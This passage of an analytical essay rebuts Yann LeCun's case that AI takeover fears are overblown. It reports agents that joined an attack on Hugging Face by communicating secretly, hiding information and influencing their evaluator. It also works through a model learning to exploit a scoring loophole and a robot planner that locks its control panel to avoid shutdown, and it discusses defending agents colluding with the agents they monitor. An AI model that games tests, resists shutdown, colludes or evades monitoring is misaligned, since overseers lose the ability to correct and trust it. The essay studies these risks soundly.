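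Fortune (2026) reports that Bengio has become more hopeful since three years earlier, when he felt "desperate" because he had no idea how to fix the problem. He now leads LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI. His optimism gives some reason to think early work can achieve something, though nobody can yet test its results on a superintelligence.

LeCun's argument also depends on the gap closing slowly and visibly, and the evidence for that is mixed. Physical skills do seem to be improving slowly. In cybersecurity, OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 and reached Critical, the next level up, about seven months later, in September. Still, this shows that a scale of warning levels can work, since reaching High led to stricter safeguards before Critical was reached. A new kind of skill might not have such a scale. The agents' message board ran for more than two days before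 the attack began, so either nobody at OpenAI noticed it or nobody understood what it would lead to. Agents will be harder to monitor if they also learn to alter the records that people check.

Using good AI against bad AI has some merit. OpenAI now uses automated systems to watch Astra's reasoning and actions and stop unauthorised ones, and it plans to give defenders more access to Astra's advanced skills. LeCun also expects everyone to have an AI assistant that will block other people's propaganda, much as a spam filter blocks spam. But the method works only if the defending system is good enough at the same task and stays on the defenders' side. In July, about 700 agents that were supposed to be working separately joined the same attack. Defending agents that are copies of the ones they monitor might do the same.

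LeCun's other answer is that faster progress in language models doesn't matter, because they aren't the route to superintelligence. He told Manyika that AI still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs". If so, recent gains in coding and mathematics don't bring a takeover much closer. He may be right, and the robots' limits are the best evidence for him. But his answer doesn't address harms that don't require superintelligence, such as a large cyberattack. It also leaves open when the breakthroughs will come. His own company is trying to make them, and language models may help researchers make them sooner.

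His preference for regulating uses has a similar gap. Rules for medical devices can cover an AI that reads X-rays. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in a company's testing programme and had no customers, so rules that covered only finished applications would not have applied to them.

### Goals without desires

The autocomplete argument depends on the claim that a text predictor has no goals. That may well be true of language models if having a goal means feeling a desire. But a system can pursue an objective without desiring anything, and its effects on people depend on that pursuit.

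In 1890, the psychologist William James contrasted iron filings with Romeo. If a card separates the filings from a magnet, they keep pressing against the card forever, but if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it. In this sense, something pursues an objective if it changes its actions when the usual way is blocked and still heads for the same result. A toaster behaves like the filings. A chess program behaves more like Romeo, because it finds another way to attack the king when its opponent blocks the first, although it has no feelings about the game.

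LeCun's own planner explicitly searches for the actions with the lowest cost. He told Manyika that someone can give it a "desired target state", but the "desire" is only a number that the planner minimizes.

A language model's objective is harder to see, because nobody writes it down as a formula for the model to minimise when it runs, but it can still come from training by trial and error. Suppose a model taking a very hard test tries the honest way 90 per cent of the time, which succeeds in one attempt in ten. The other 10 per cent of the time it uses a loophole in the scoring, which succeeds in eight attempts in ten. Honest successes then make up 9 per cent of all attempts, and loophole successes 8 per cent. In a simple version of such training, engineers keep only the successful attempts and train the model to produce more like them. After one round the model uses the loophole about 47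 per cent of the time, and after two rounds about 88 per cent. It still predicts tokens at each step, but it now behaves as though its goal were a high score.

These numbers are invented, and investigators haven't shown that training of this kind caused the July attack. But the example shows what is wrong with LeCun's claim that somebody must deliberately build in a bad motive, because the engineers in it intended only to reward success. A reader of the Planned Obsolescence post similarly suggested that the agents in the attack were trying very hard to complete their task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do it.

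LeCun could rightly say that cheating on a test is far from wanting to dominate anyone, but the worry about domination is that control can be useful for almost any objective. A warehouse robot, for example, might have a planner that maximises the number of parcels delivered by evening. The robot will deliver 100 if it runs all day, but there is a 20 per cent chance that staff will switch it off at midday, when it has delivered 50. Its expected total is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50, or 90. If it can lock the control panel first, the total rises to 100. The planner therefore locks the panel, although it has no fear of being switched off and no interest in power.

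Engineers can add a guardrail, as LeCun proposes. If locking the panel carries a penalty of 20 parcels, that plan scores 80 and the robot leaves the panel alone. But if the robot could also park somewhere staff can't reach, the penalty wouldn't apply, because the engineers thought only of the panel. LeCun's method is to notice this and correct the guardrail. That works well for a warehouse robot, since somebody can unplug it or wait for the battery to run out, but badly for a system capable enough to make its first serious mistake irreversible. This is why Bengio told the Wall Street Journal in October 2025 that machines that are much smarter than people and have "their own preservation goals" would be dangerous, as Fortune reports.

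LeCun's orangutan example is less reassuring than he intends. Orangutans are critically endangered, mainly because people have cut down their forests and hunted them. The companies that clear the land want timber and palm oil, and have no particular wish to dominate orangutans. LeCun calls the fear that AI might likewise eliminate people simply because it doesn't care about them "preposterous", because AI won't be a species competing with humans and engineers will make it submissive. But the companies weren't competing with orangutans for status either, so his argument depends on the engineers succeeding, which Bengio and Amodei doubt.

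An obedient machine would also obey people who want to do harm. Under LeCun's proposed guardrails, the machine should obey humans unless that would hurt other humans, but somebody has to define hurting people in a way that a computer can apply. Anyone with the weights of an open model can also try to remove the guardrail by training the model further.

None of this shows that agents will inevitably seek power. An agent that works on one short task and then stops has little use for lasting control. Astra's record with the decoys, if it carries over to real work, suggests that training can keep a model within its task even when a shortcut would help. So the evidence doesn't show that text predictors must have harmful objectives, or that they can't.

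LeCun's position on whether language models can be controlled has shifted. In March 2024 he told Fridman that people who call them uncontrollable are right, and that AI with explicit objectives would solve the problem. In Seoul in October 2026 he said developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. Both remarks can be partly true, since fine-tuning makes forbidden answers rarer without ruling them out. But his best argument for safety applies to planners with guardrails, which hardly anyone uses outside research, while companies already give real tasks to the language models he called uncontrollable.

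An explicit objective would make the planner easier to inspect, but it would also make it the clearest case of a machine with a goal, which nobody could dismiss as autocomplete. Alliancy's report of the Sciences Po lecture ends with the remark that the world models LeCun plans to build seem to be the ones worth worrying about.
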